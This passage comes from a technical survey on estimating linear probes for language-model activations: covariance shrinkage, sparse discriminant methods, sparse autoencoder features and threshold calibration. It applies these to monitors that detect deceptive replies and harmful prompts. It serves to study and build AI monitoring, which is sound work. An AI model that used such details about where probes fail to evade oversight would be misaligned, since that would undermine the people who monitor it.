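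The benefit of a negative ridge is modest at realistic sizes. In the example, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is about 1.3, and the best value on the ordinary path is near λ = −0.9. This value raises AUROC from just under 0.68 to about 0.70 if the classes differ along the weak directions, but lowers it from 0.98 to 0.96 if they differ along the strong ones. Sadeghi and Becker tried only positive values, but AUROC in their experiments fell when λ dropped well below τ, so a negative ridge would probably not have helped them.

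### Friedman's rule and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage

Jerome Friedman proposed regularised discriminant analysis in 1989, with two settings. One mixes each class's own covariance with the pooled covariance, which gives a range of rules between quadratic and linear. The other mixes the result with a multiple of the identity matrix. Friedman chose both by cross-validation. If one uses only the pooled covariance, the second setting gives

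(1 − a)S + aτI, with a = λ/(λ + τ).

This matrix is proportional to S + λI, so Friedman's linear rule and the ridge path give the same set of probes. When λ = τ, a = 1/2.

Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf (2004) derived a formula for a that needs no cross-validation. They chose the mixture whose expected squared distance from the true covariance is smallest, where the squared distance between two matrices is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Let N² be the expected squared distance between S and Σ, which is sampling noise, and let B² be the squared distance between Σ and τI, which measures how wrong the simple matrix is. The mixture's expected error is

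(1 − a)²N² + a²B²,

and it is smallest at a = N²/(N² + B²). Writing x_i for a training activation minus its class mean, one estimates this from the data as

a = min{ 1, (1/n²) Σ_i ‖x_i x_i' − S‖² / ‖S − τI‖² }.

The numerator estimates the noise. The denominator estimates noise and bias together, since the distance from S to τI includes both.

For Gaussian data with an effective rank r much smaller than d, the formula works out to a ridge of

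λ ≈ (r/n)τ.

With an effective rank of 100 and 200 examples, the ridge is about half of τ. Some software applies the formula to each class separately and averages the two matrices, which roughly doubles the ridge because each class has half the examples.

Ledoit and Wolf's criterion measures error in the covariance matrix, and a covariance estimate that does well on it can still make a poor probe. The error is a squared distance, which depends mostly on the large eigenvalues, but a probe uses the inverse of the matrix, which depends mostly on the small ones. The criterion also ignores the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker fitted each sentiment direction on 1,000 reviews, so if the effective rank was about 100, Ledoit–Wolf would have given roughly 0.1τ. The best probes in the first set of texts used 10 to 30 times as much.

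A single outlier dimension can make the formula shrink far too little. Suppose all 4,096 dimensions are uncorrelated with variance 1. Ledoit–Wolf then correctly shrinks almost completely, and with 4,096 examples and Δ = 3 the error is close to 10.6%. If the variance of one uninformative dimension is raised to 10,000, S is far from a multiple of the identity, so a falls below 0.001. The other dimensions are as hard to estimate as before but receive almost no ridge, and the error rises to about 35%. Dropping or rescaling the outlier dimension first would solve the problem.

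A drawback of rescaling is that it changes which directions the ridge damps. The scikit-learn documentation page *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* describes complete shrinkage as using a diagonal matrix of the individual variances. Shrinking toward this matrix handles outlier dimensions better than shrinking toward a multiple of the identity.

The library's default settings are a poor choice for probing because the default solver does not support shrinkage. With fewer examples than dimensions, that solver works only within the directions of sampled variation, much like S⁺, the pseudo-inverse with an error of 46% in the earlier comparison. Users have to choose another solver and turn shrinkage on. For Gaussian data, the documentation recommends a different formula, Oracle Approximating Shrinkage, on the grounds that its estimate has a smaller squared error and will therefore lead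 to better classification. For the reasons above, a smaller squared error doesn't guarantee better classification.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of these options on language models. Its detector for harmful prompts fits a Fisher direction at every layer and scores the last token along each one. A small neural network then classifies the prompt from seven summaries of these scores, such as how steadily they rise from layer to layer. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. The first three columns of results use the full training set.

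| Covariance | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | With 100 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inverse | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| Diagonal only | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Fixed ridge, λ = 0.01 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |
| None (mean difference) | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 | not reported |

A numerical problem, such as low-precision arithmetic with a nearly singular matrix, seems a more likely cause of the raw inverse's collapse than too few examples. The full training set has more than 10,000 examples for about 4,096 dimensions. At that ratio and Δ = 3, the error formula for the raw inverse predicts an error of at most 15%, compared with a best possible 6.7%.

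The other full-data results lie within 1.4 points of each other on every model. Ledoit–Wolf gains only 0.5 to 0.8 points over the mean difference, much less than in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. The detector combines many layers before classifying, which may hide differences between the individual directions.

Mohammad and Bayazıt describe Ledoit–Wolf as particularly useful with few examples, but in their table the fixed ridge beats it by 2.1 points with 100 examples. Their ridge value, 0.01, is close to the τ that Sadeghi and Becker measured in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, so it may have been near τ by luck. The same value would have had no effect in Gemma. With 100 examples, Ledoit–Wolf would choose a value below τ whenever the effective rank is below about 100.

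Shrinkage also matters for much smaller matrices. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one truthfulness probe per layer, then compared Fisher's method with a plain average for combining the probes' scores, using 18 pairs of model and dataset. Fisher's method has to estimate only the covariance between the layers' scores, which has 528 distinct entries for 32 layers.

With all the training data, the unshrunk Fisher rule and the average were within 0.72 AUROC points of each other. With a sixteenth of the data, the unshrunk rule fell behind the average in every combination, by 0.2 to 9.2 points, while a shrunk version stayed within 0.58 points of it. Guo and colleagues picked the shrinkage strength that did best on the held-out data, so the 0.58 figure is a best case. Even with all the data, the shrunk version picked this way beat the average by a mean of only 0.24 points.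 The layers' scores overlap so much that no weighting could gain much, and shrinkage mostly kept the Fisher rule from falling behind the average.

### Dropping correlations or directions

The diagonal rule, which is Ng and Jordan's version of naive Bayes, divides each entry of the mean difference by that dimension's variance. It needs no matrix inverse.

Bickel and Levina bounded the price of ignoring the correlations. Suppose the means and variances are known, and let K be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. The diagonal rule then retains at least a fraction

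2√K / (1 + K)

of the Fisher distance. The two-dimensional example with a correlation of 0.8 has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, so K = 9 and the bound is 0.6. The mean difference separates the classes by 1 and the Fisher direction by 1.67, so this example meets the bound exactly.

The guarantee weakens quickly as correlations get stronger. At Δ = 3, where the best possible error is 6.7%, it allows an error of up to 19% for K = 10 and 38% for K = 100. Activations probably have a far larger K, for which the bound guarantees almost nothing. The rule may do better than this in practice, because the worst case requires a mean difference split evenly between the most and least variable directions. In Mohammad and Bayazıt's full-data results, the diagonal rule was about one point behind Ledoit–Wolf and slightly behind even the mean difference.

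Rescaling individual dimensions doesn't change how the diagonal rule ranks examples, but rotating the space does. The opposite is true of the ridge. In the residual stream, the diagonal rule therefore depends on a basis that may not be meaningful, although it protects against outlier dimensions that line up with the axes.

Another shortcut is to keep only the leading principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and apply Fisher's formula within them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) did this with 200 components of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations. It used the resulting direction only to measure how accurately a probe could classify, and used the plain mean difference to trace which parts of the model produce a concept.

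They say the reduction was needed because dimensions outnumber training examples, but they also list 5,000 examples per class, with 80% used for training. With those 8,000 training examples, S would have an inverse even without the reduction. The reduction could still help. At Δ = 3, the formula for the plain inverse gives an error of 11.7% in 2,304 dimensions and 7.0% in 200, if the 200 components contain the entire mean difference.

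The weakness of the principal-component rule is that it gives low-variance directions no weight, even though the classes may differ there. The ridge gives those directions the most weight. In the example with ten strong directions, keeping ten components would work almost perfectly if the classes differed along those ten and fail almost completely if they differed elsewhere. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that true and false statements were thoroughly mixed along the directions of highest variance, which is a reason to keep many components when probing for truth. But keeping nearly as many components as examples makes the inverse unstable again.

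### Borrowing the covariance from unlabelled text

Estimating the covariance doesn't require labels, which are scarce. A researcher can run the model on any amount of unlabelled text, estimate the covariance from those activations, and use the labelled examples only for the mean difference. With 100,000 independent activations, d/n for the covariance falls from 20 to 0.04, and the estimate has a stable inverse.

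This assumes that the unlabelled activations vary in the same way as the labelled ones do within each class. Activations from replies to trivia questions and from ordinary web pages probably vary differently. If the labelled texts all share a template, for instance, web text varies along directions that are nearly constant in the labelled data, and the probe needlessly gives those directions less weight.

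A less obvious problem arises when the unlabelled text contains both classes. If a fraction π of it is positive, its covariance is

Σ + π(1 − π)δδ'.

The extra term was harmless in the least-squares version of Fisher's method because that version estimated the mean difference from the same data. Here the mean difference δ̂ comes from a small separate sample, and its noise points in directions other than δ. By the Sherman–Morrison identity, the inverse divides the true part of the mean difference by 1 + π(1 − π)Δ² and leaves most of the noise unchanged. In the running example with Δ = 3 and an even mixture, the signal shrinks by a factor of 3.25, and AUROC falls to about 0.59, compared with 0.75 for an exact Σ. The loss is about 0.02 if only 1% of the unlabelled text is positive, so a borrowed covariance suits rare behaviours better than common ones.

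Even with the exact Σ, the AUROC is only 0.75, compared with 0.98 for a perfect probe, because class means estimated from 200 labels are very noisy. Whitening with the true covariance spreads that noise equally over all 4,096 dimensions. In the example with ten strong directions, the full inverse of the exact covariance separates the classes by 0.94 standard deviations, whichever directions they differ along. If they differ along the strong directions, this is far worse than the plain mean difference, which separates them by 2.97 standard deviations.

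A ridge is therefore useful even when the covariance is known exactly. With the exact Σ and λ = 1 (about three times τ), the separation is 2.86 if the classes differ along the strong directions and 0.84 if they differ along the weak ones. The ridge recovers nearly all of the separation in the first case and loses a little in the second.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports such harm from whitening on real data, in the related problem of recognising, without labels, inputs from classes that a network was not trained on. The detector used 77 features that describe how switching off some of the network's attention heads changes its representation, and it measured an input's distance from the familiar ones after whitening. In the settings examined, 86 to 94% of the squared mean difference lay in the tenth of directions with the highest variance, but 9 to 27% of the whitened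 distance's separation came from nearly singular directions that held at most 0.5% of the signal.

Gradually reducing the whitening towards ordinary distance improved AUROC in most settings, by up to 0.08, though a minority got slightly worse. Whitening hurts an unlabelled detector more than a Fisher probe because the detector adds up deviations in every direction, with no labels to identify the ones that matter. A Fisher classifier using the labels reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00 on the same features.

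## Sparse discriminants

A ridge gives all 4,096 dimensions nonzero weights, and each weight adds noise from an estimated mean. Sparse discriminants set most of the weights to exactly zero. This works if a few coordinates (individual dimensions of the activation) are enough to distinguish the classes. If ten are enough, Fisher's method has to estimate ten mean differences and 55 variances and covariances, instead of 4,096 and 8.4 million.

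Assuming sparsity can reduce error considerably. In the running example with Δ = 3, uncorrelated dimensions and equal variances, the mean-difference probe has an error of 32%. If the classes differ in only ten coordinates and the probe uses just those, the error is 6.9%, close to the lowest possible 6.7%.

Usually nobody knows the ten coordinates in advance, but here they can be identified from the data. Each has a mean difference of 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 with a standard error of 0.14, a difference of 6.7 standard errors. Keeping every coordinate whose estimated difference exceeds 4 standard errors finds nearly all ten, plus a false one in about a quarter of datasets, and gives an error of 7.0%.

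When the same Δ is spread over 100 coordinates, each true difference is only 2.1 standard errors, and a cutoff of 4 keeps about three of the hundred. A lower cutoff keeps more of them but also keeps dozens of false ones. The best cutoff gives an error of about 27%, compared with 8.7% for a probe given the right 100 coordinates.

### Sparsity in δ, in Σ and in their product

Sparsity can refer to the mean difference δ, the covariance Σ or the Fisher direction Σ⁻¹δ, and any of these can be sparse without the others. In the earlier two-coordinate example, δ was (1, 0) and the correlation was 0.8, so the Fisher direction was (1, −0.8). Selecting coordinates by a test for mean differences would discard the second one and reduce AUROC from 0.88 to 0.76.

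A coordinate can also get zero weight even though its mean differs between the classes. If δ is (1, 0.8), both coordinates' means differ, but the Fisher direction is (1, 0). The second coordinate's difference is exactly what its correlation with the first would predict, so it adds no information. More generally, Cai and Liu (2011) show in *A Direct Estimation Approach to Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis* that whenever δ equals a column of Σ, the Fisher direction has a single nonzero weight, even if δ and Σ⁻¹ have no zeros.

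Ranking coordinates by their mean differences can therefore pick the wrong ones. In an example from *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space*, three coordinates with unit variance have mean differences of 4, 0.5 and 1, and the first two have a correlation of −0.25. The first and third have the largest differences, but they give a Fisher distance of 4.12, while the first and second give 4.29.

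Cai and Liu also bound the number of nonzero weights. If δ has k₁ nonzero entries and each column of Σ⁻¹ has at most k₂, then Σ⁻¹δ has at most k₁k₂. The k₂ limit only needs to hold for columns whose coordinates have a mean difference. In one of their simulations, the correlation between coordinates i and j is 0.8 to the power |i − j|. This Σ has no zeros, but its inverse has at most three nonzero entries per column. The first ten coordinates have a mean difference, and the Fisher direction has eleven nonzero weights.

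Activations vary mostly along a few directions. If these directions involve many coordinates, neither Σ nor its inverse is sparse. In the simplest case, every pair of 1,000 coordinates has a correlation of 0.5, as if each coordinate were the sum of its own noise and a shared factor. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in ten coordinates and are equal in the rest. Up to scale, the Fisher direction gives each of the ten a weight of 1 and each of the other 990 a weight of about −0.01.

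Together, those small weights estimate the common factor and subtract it from the score. The best rule that uses only the ten coordinates has an error of 25%, compared with 1.3% for the full Fisher direction. Adding ten of the coordinates with no mean difference lowers the error to 5.3%. So a useful sparse estimator has to select some coordinates for their correlations alone.

### Screening, then an independence rule

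The simplest sparse method tests each coordinate separately. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, compute the two-sample t-statistic

T_j = δ̂_j / √(v₁ⱼ/n₁ + v₀ⱼ/n₀),

where v₁ⱼ and v₀ⱼ are the variances of coordinate j in the two classes and n₁ and n₀ are the class sizes. They keep the m coordinates with the largest |T_j| and apply the diagonal rule to them.

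To choose m, they maximise an estimate of signal relative to noise. For balanced classes it is

G² / [ℓ(G + 4m/n)],

where G is the sum of δ̂_j² divided by the variance over the chosen coordinates, and ℓ is the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. Every added coordinate contributes 4/n of noise, so a coordinate with a real but small mean difference can be worth leaving out.

Fan and Fan simulated data with 4,500 coordinates, about 90 of which had a mean difference between the classes, and 30 training examples per class. The diagonal rule had an error of 25.2% with all the coordinates and 1.3% with the best number of coordinates. Setting the number with their formula gave 30 coordinates on average and an error of 1.5%. The simulation had 75 dimensions per training example, a far worse ratio than in the running example, but the correlations were weak and a few coordinates had large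 mean differences.

Mai, Zou and Yuan (2011) object that such rules ignore correlations, so they can select misleading coordinates and classify poorly. The example with a common factor supports this objection, since screening finds the ten coordinates with a mean difference but cannot find the others, whose means don't differ.

### Penalising the weights

Other estimators choose the coordinates and their weights in one optimisation. Most penalise or limit ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty grows at the same rate however small a weight is, so a weight stays at exactly zero when moving it would improve the fit by less than it adds to the penalty. A ridge penalty uses squared weights and is almost flat near zero, so it rarely removes a coordinate.

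Witten and Tibshirani (2011) put this penalty into Fisher's own criterion. In the notation of Clemmensen, Hastie and colleagues (2011), in *Sparse Discriminant Analysis*, their problem for two classes is to

maximise w'S_B w − κ‖w‖₁ subject to w'(S_W + Ω)w = 1.

Here κ sets the strength of the penalty and Ω is a matrix, such as a multiple of the identity, that makes the sum invertible. The problem is hard because w'S_B w is convex, so maximising it can lead to a local optimum. Witten and Tibshirani repeatedly replace this term with a simpler function that lies below it and touches it at the current w. Each resulting problem is easy to solve, and the original objective never decreases.

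*Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA* (2013) lists their method among those that treat coordinates as independent, an assumption it argues is unrealistic in most applications. In this diagonal form, the method ignores correlations between coordinates, as screening does.

Clemmensen and colleagues start from the least-squares version of Fisher's method. They estimate the numbers that code the classes together with the weights, a procedure called optimal scoring. With two classes the codes are fixed up to sign, and if Ω is the identity, the problem reduces to

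minimise ‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖² + κ‖w‖₁,

where y holds the codes and the rows of X are the activations minus their overall mean. This is the elastic net, a convex regression problem that standard software solves. With more than two classes, the algorithm alternates between updating the codes and updating the weights, and may stop at a local optimum.

Setting α to zero gives the lasso, which can select at most n coordinates (200 in the running example). Clemmensen and colleagues keep the ridge term partly to avoid this limit and partly because it tends to give correlated coordinates similar weights. Mai and colleagues use penalised least squares with fixed codes, which *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) describes as a direct way to obtain the Fisher direction.

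Cai and Liu estimate that direction without a regression. The true direction solves Σw = δ, so they look for weights that nearly solve the same equation with the estimates:

minimise ‖w‖₁ subject to |(Sw − δ̂)_j| ≤ t for every coordinate j.

The tolerance t allows for noise in both estimates and is chosen by cross-validation. The problem is a linear program, with 8,192 variables and 16,384 constraints in the running example, and S does not need to be invertible. Cai and Liu point out that estimating Σ⁻¹ by a comparable method would take d times as much computation, because it requires solving a similar problem for each of the d columns.

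The lasso and the linear program are closely related. At the lasso's solution, no entry of

S_W w − c(1 − δ̂'w)δ̂, with c = n₁n₀/n,

can exceed κ/2 in absolute value. Apart from the scale of w, this is Cai and Liu's constraint. The lasso picks a different point from the same kind of set, so a large difference between the two probes on real data would probably come from how someone chose the penalties.

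The ROAD method (short for regularised optimal affine discriminant) minimises the variance of the score while fixing the separation of the training means:

minimise w'Sw subject to w'δ̂ = 1 and ‖w‖₁ ≤ b.

At the smallest feasible b, the probe uses only the coordinate with the largest estimated difference. As b increases, the probe can use more coordinates, and if S is invertible, it eventually reaches the Fisher direction. With fewer examples than dimensions, increasing b eventually leads to data piling instead, so b has to stay small enough to prevent that.

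Replacing the limit with a term λ‖w‖² added to the variance gives the ridge probe (S + λI)⁻¹δ̂, up to scale. *Sparse Fisher's discriminant analysis with thresholded linear constraints* (Luo and Qi, 2015) adds a mixture of ‖w‖² and ‖w‖₁² to the denominator of Fisher's criterion, so one parameter moves the probe from a pure ridge to a sparse solution.

The final approach estimates δ and Σ separately. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis by Thresholding for High Dimensional Data*, set small entries of δ̂ and small off-diagonal entries of S to zero, then put the results into Fisher's formula. This requires both δ and Σ to be approximately sparse, a stronger assumption than sparsity of the product Σ⁻¹δ.

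### How the estimators compare

*A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* tests several methods on the example with a common factor, using 300 training examples per class in 1,000 dimensions. The table gives median errors on new data.

| Correlation between coordinates | Σ and δ known | ROAD | Ridge, then thresholding | Screening | Diagonal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 6.0% | 6.3% | 5.7% | 11.2% |
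| 0.2 | 4.0% | 5.3% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 34.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 25.3% | 43.5% |

Without correlations, screening does as well as ROAD. At a correlation of 0.5, screening has an error of 25.3%, close to the 25% that the formula gives for the ten coordinates alone. The method in the fourth column shrinks the covariance with a ridge and then sets small weights to zero. It is never far behind ROAD, so handling the covariance well matters more here than the exact form of the sparsity penalty. However, these simulations have fewer than two dimensions per example, while the running example has about 20.

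In one of Cai and Liu's simulations, the sparsity assumption is wrong because more than 88% of the true weights are nonzero. With 200 examples per class and 800 dimensions, their linear program has an error of 14.9%, compared with 3.1% for a rule that uses the true Σ and δ. Screening does worse, with an error of 23.5%, even though Cai and Liu gave it the coordinates that had a mean difference.

Thresholding the covariance is riskier. When every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.5, Σ has no small entries to remove, and the thresholded estimate may have no inverse. Cai and Liu measured errors of 41.5% at 400 dimensions and 13.3% at 800 for Shao and colleagues' rule, compared with 2.3% and 2.5% for Cai and Liu's own rule. Shao and colleagues' rule does worse at 400 dimensions because its error peaks when d equals n.

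On gene expression data from 72 leukaemia patients, Shao and colleagues' method misclassified 2 patients in leave-one-out tests, compared with 7 for Fisher's method with a generalised inverse. But they chose the two thresholds to minimise that same leave-one-out error, so their error count is somewhat optimistic. The result is also less sparse than the name suggests, since 2,492 of the 7,129 genes, about a third, kept a nonzero mean difference.

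### How many labels the theory requires

Cai and Liu prove that the error of their rule tends to the lowest possible one, as n and d grow, if the number s of nonzero weights in Σ⁻¹δ is much smaller than

√(n / log d).

The natural logarithm of 4,096 is 8.3, so with 200 labels, n/log d is about 24 and its square root is 4.9. Even a direction with five nonzero weights does not comfortably meet the condition.

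A weaker condition, that s·log d be much smaller than n, is enough if every nonzero weight is at least a constant times (log d/n)^(1/4), which is 0.45 here. In the opening example with ten coordinates, the weights are 0.95 and s·log d is 83, compared with n = 200. With 100 coordinates, the weights are 0.3 and s·log d is 832, so the example meets neither condition. This agrees with the direct calculation, in which selection worked well for ten coordinates and poorly for 100. The theorem does not specify its constants, so these numbers give only the approximate scale of the limits.

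Girard (2009), in *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis*, proves a rate for the simpler case where the covariance is diagonal. The excess error of a diagonal rule with a suitable threshold is then of order s·log d/n, so four times as many labels should cut it to about a quarter. Extra coordinates add little error, because doubling d adds only 0.7 to log d.

Outlier dimensions make the conditions harder to meet. Cai and Liu's more general theorem replaces n/log d with n/(K log d), where K is the largest variance of any coordinate. If one coordinate has variance 10,000 and the rest have variance 1, the square root shrinks by a factor of 100. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation first avoids this.

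Even with unlabelled text, we still need an assumption about δ. Shao and colleagues prove that if Δ stays bounded while d/n grows without limit, the accuracy of Fisher's rule falls to chance even when Σ is known exactly.

### Rotating the axes destroys sparsity

All these results assume that the classes differ in only a few of the given coordinates. The residual stream has no preferred axes in theory, so there is no reason to expect this. If we randomly rotate the space in the example with ten informative coordinates, the mean-difference and ridge probes perform as before, but the mean difference spreads over all 4,096 coordinates, at about 0.047 in each. That is a third of a standard error, which is too small for screening to detect.

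Trained models depart from the theory. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) found that a few dimensions in large language models take values up to 20 times as large as the others. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) identified the Adam optimiser as the most likely cause. Adam rescales the training updates separately for each coordinate, so it treats the axes differently from other directions.

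An outlier dimension shows that one axis is special, however, which is only weak evidence that a property such as deception lies along a few axes. If the dimension is large for every text, it mostly adds variance. No published study appears to have fitted the sparse Fisher estimators above to residual-stream activations. The evidence for them comes from simulations and from data such as gene expression, where each coordinate measures a particular gene.

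One can also choose axes along which the features are uncorrelated. Girard notes that for stationary signals, whose statistics do not change over time, a Fourier transform makes the covariance diagonal. For activations, the principal components of a large unlabelled sample would do the same. A diagonal rule in those coordinates accounts for all the correlations, and thresholding it relies on the classes differing along only a few components. But a concept need not align with the principal components any better than with the original axes.

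Neurons are a more natural choice for a sparse probe because a transformer's feed-forward layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the activations would change what the model computes. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes limited to k neurons for more than 100 properties of text, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, some properties seemed to have dedicated neurons, so a single neuron was a good classifier. In early layers, many properties required combinations of neurons that also responded to other things. Larger models had sparser representations on average, with many exceptions.

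### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder learns a new set of coordinates from unlabelled activations. In its simplest form, it computes

f = max(0, Ax + a), and then reconstructs x ≈ Bf + b.

Here f has many more entries than x, often 16,000 or more. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the number or size of the nonzero entries, so only a small share of the entries in f are nonzero for any one token. Researchers call these entries features or latents. Many of the features respond to something a person can describe, such as legal language or a particular topic.

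If a property corresponds to a few features, a sparse probe might need very few labels. Going from 4,096 to 131,072 coordinates raises log d from 8.3 to 11.8, so in theory a dictionary 32 times as large requires only 42% more labels for the same s. Reducing s from 100 to 10 would far outweigh that increase. Like a borrowed covariance, the autoencoder is learned from unlabeled text.

The theory fits features less well than this suggests, because most features are zero most of the time. Suppose a feature is active at the last token of 5% of deceptive replies and 1% of honest ones. In a sample of 100 replies of each kind, it would be active in five deceptive replies and one honest reply on average. If the feature had nothing to do with deception, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five, and there are thousands of other features to compare it with.

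*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested the idea on 113 binary classification datasets, mainly with activations from Gemma-2-9B. Its autoencoder probes kept the features with the largest mean differences between the classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines did not use the autoencoder and included logistic regression on the ordinary activations. One set of experiments varied the number of training labels from a handful to about a thousand. Others made the classes unbalanced, corrupted some labels or changed the distribution of the test data.

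They tested whether adding autoencoder probes to a researcher's existing methods improves results. For each dataset, they selected the method with the best validation score, once from the baselines alone and once from the baselines plus the autoencoder probes. This is a fairer test than counting wins, because any method will win on some of the 113 datasets by luck. Autoencoder probes won on some datasets, but adding them did not consistently improve results, even when labels were scarce.

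This is strong evidence against large gains from sparsity with few labels, at least for the autoencoders available in early 2025. An autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly and may lose part of the signal. A property such as deception may also be spread over so many features that s is too large for 200 labels.

The test provides less evidence about the Fisher estimators in particular. Choosing features by their mean differences is a form of screening, so it misses features that help only through their correlations with others. Cai and Liu's linear program or the ROAD method could select these, and running either on the same features and datasets would show whether the missed features matter.

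## Setting the threshold and testing the probe

A monitor that raises alarms needs a threshold as well as a direction. A researcher with only 200 labeled examples has to use them to fit the direction, set the threshold and estimate the error rate.

### The midpoint and the class frequencies

Take any direction, and let a₁ and a₀ be the average scores of the positive and negative class and v the variance of the scores within each class. If the scores are Gaussian, the log-likelihood ratio at a score s is

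[(a₁ − a₀)/v] × [s − (a₁ + a₀)/2].

This is zero halfway between the averages, so the midpoint is the best threshold when the classes are equally common and both kinds of error cost the same. If a fraction π of cases is positive, the best threshold is

(a₁ + a₀)/2 + [v/(a₁ − a₀)] log((1 − π)/π).

For the exact Fisher direction, v equals a₁ − a₀ and the factor before the logarithm is 1. For a ridge or mean-difference probe, the factor can be any positive number because it depends on the length of w. *A Large Dimensional Study of Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (Elkhalil, Kammoun and colleagues, 2017) analyses a regularised rule that adds the logarithm without this factor. The rule's scores are λ times those of the probe (S + λI)⁻¹δ̂, so at λ = 0.01 the logarithm moves the threshold 100 times as far, relative to the spread of the scores, as it would for that probe.

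Suppose the class means lie 3 standard deviations apart and 1% of replies are deceptive. The formula puts the threshold 1.53 standard deviations above the midpoint, where the probe catches 49% of deceptive replies and flags 0.12% of honest ones. This threshold minimises the total number of errors, but few people would want a monitor that misses half of the deceptive replies. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, π gets 20 times the weight in the formula, and the probe then catches 83% of deceptive replies and flags 2.1% of honest ones.

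The value of π has to come from the setting where the monitor will run. The training set usually can't supply it, because the researcher chose how many examples of each class to collect.

### Unequal class sizes bias the midpoint

The formula needs the average scores of new examples. The obvious estimate of the midpoint scores the two training means and averages the results, but this is biased when the classes differ in size. The mean-difference probe shows why. Its estimated midpoint is

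½(m₁ + m₀)'(m₁ − m₀) = ½(‖m₁‖² − ‖m₀‖²).

Noise makes a squared length too large on average, by tr(Σ)/n₁ for the positive mean and tr(Σ)/n₀ for the negative one. The midpoint is therefore too high by

½ tr(Σ)(1/n₁ − 1/n₀).

With 20 positives and 180 negatives, the threshold moves towards the positives and the probe misses too many of them. The table is for Δ = 3 and uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance.

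| Dimensions | AUROC | Missed positives, midpoint | False alarms, midpoint | Either error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 27.5% | 3.9% | 11.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 98.6% | under 0.1% | 28.8% |
| 4,096 | 0.66 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 38.5% |

The correction moves the threshold but doesn't change the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect AUROC. A paper that reported only AUROC would make the probe in the second row look moderately good, but with the midpoint threshold that probe would almost never flag anything.

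For the plain Fisher probe, Wang and Jiang correct the bias by adding

[(n − 2)/(n − d − 3)] × (d/2)(1/n₁ − 1/n₀)

to the score before comparing it with the midpoint. They point out that Moran and Murphy had the same rule in 1979. In the limit of large n and d, it does as well as a threshold computed from the true class means.

Their version for the ridge probe also works with fewer examples than dimensions. Let q be the sum of e_k/(e_k + λ) over the eigenvalues e_k of S, which is roughly the number of directions whose variance in the training data is well above λ. The correction is then

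½(1/n₁ − 1/n₀) × q/(1 − q/(n − 2)),

and q needs only the eigenvalues of the n × n matrix. When λ is very small, q approaches n − 2 and the correction becomes extremely sensitive to it.

Equal class sizes remove the bias only if the classes have the same covariance. In general, the mean-difference probe's midpoint is off by ½(tr(Σ₁)/n₁ − tr(Σ₀)/n₀), and Elkhalil and colleagues' result for the ridge probe contains a similar difference of traces. If deceptive replies vary more than honest ones, the midpoint is still biased with 100 examples of each. Setting the threshold on held-out scores avoids having to model this bias.

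### Training scores mislead

Training scores cannot replace held-out scores. With data piling, any threshold between the two piles separates the training classes without error. Adding a ridge makes this problem less obvious but does not remove it.

Even the mean-difference probe scores training examples differently from new ones, because each training example contributes to one of the class means that define the direction. In the running example with 100 examples per class, uncorrelated dimensions and Δ = 3, training negatives score on average 4.3 standard deviations lower than new negatives. A threshold that 1% of training negatives exceed would flag about 98% of new negatives. With 100 dimensions instead of 4,096, a threshold set the same way would flag about 2%.

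### Leave-one-out scores from a single fit

Leave-one-out validation scores each example with a probe trained on the other n − 1 examples. The ridge-regression shortcut described earlier gives all these scores without refitting. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) presents Golub and colleagues' (1979) short argument for this shortcut.

Let y_i* be the prediction for example i from a fit without it. If we put the example back with y_i* as its label, the fit stays the same, because the new point already lies exactly on it. Fitted values are linear in the labels, and h_i, the i-th diagonal entry of the matrix H from the section on Fisher's criterion, gives the effect of example i's label on its own fitted value. So changing that label from y_i to y_i* changes the fitted value from ŷ_i to

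y_i* = ŷ_i + h_i(y_i* − y_i),

and rearranging gives

y_i − y_i* = (y_i − ŷ_i)/(1 − h_i).

Computing H from centred activations and fitting the intercept separately changes the denominator to 1 − h_i − 1/n, as *A New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2022) shows for ordinary least squares. The 1/n term matters when there are many dimensions, because h_i is then often close to 1. With n = 200 and h_i = 0.99, leaving out 1/n would halve the estimated error.

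The formula holds only if nothing else changes between fits. Treder shows that it fails for shrinkage towards τI if each training set gets its own τ, and recommends a fixed ridge instead. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage has the same problem because it also depends on the training set. *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (2020) notes that standardising the data once, before holding any out, is also not true cross-validation.

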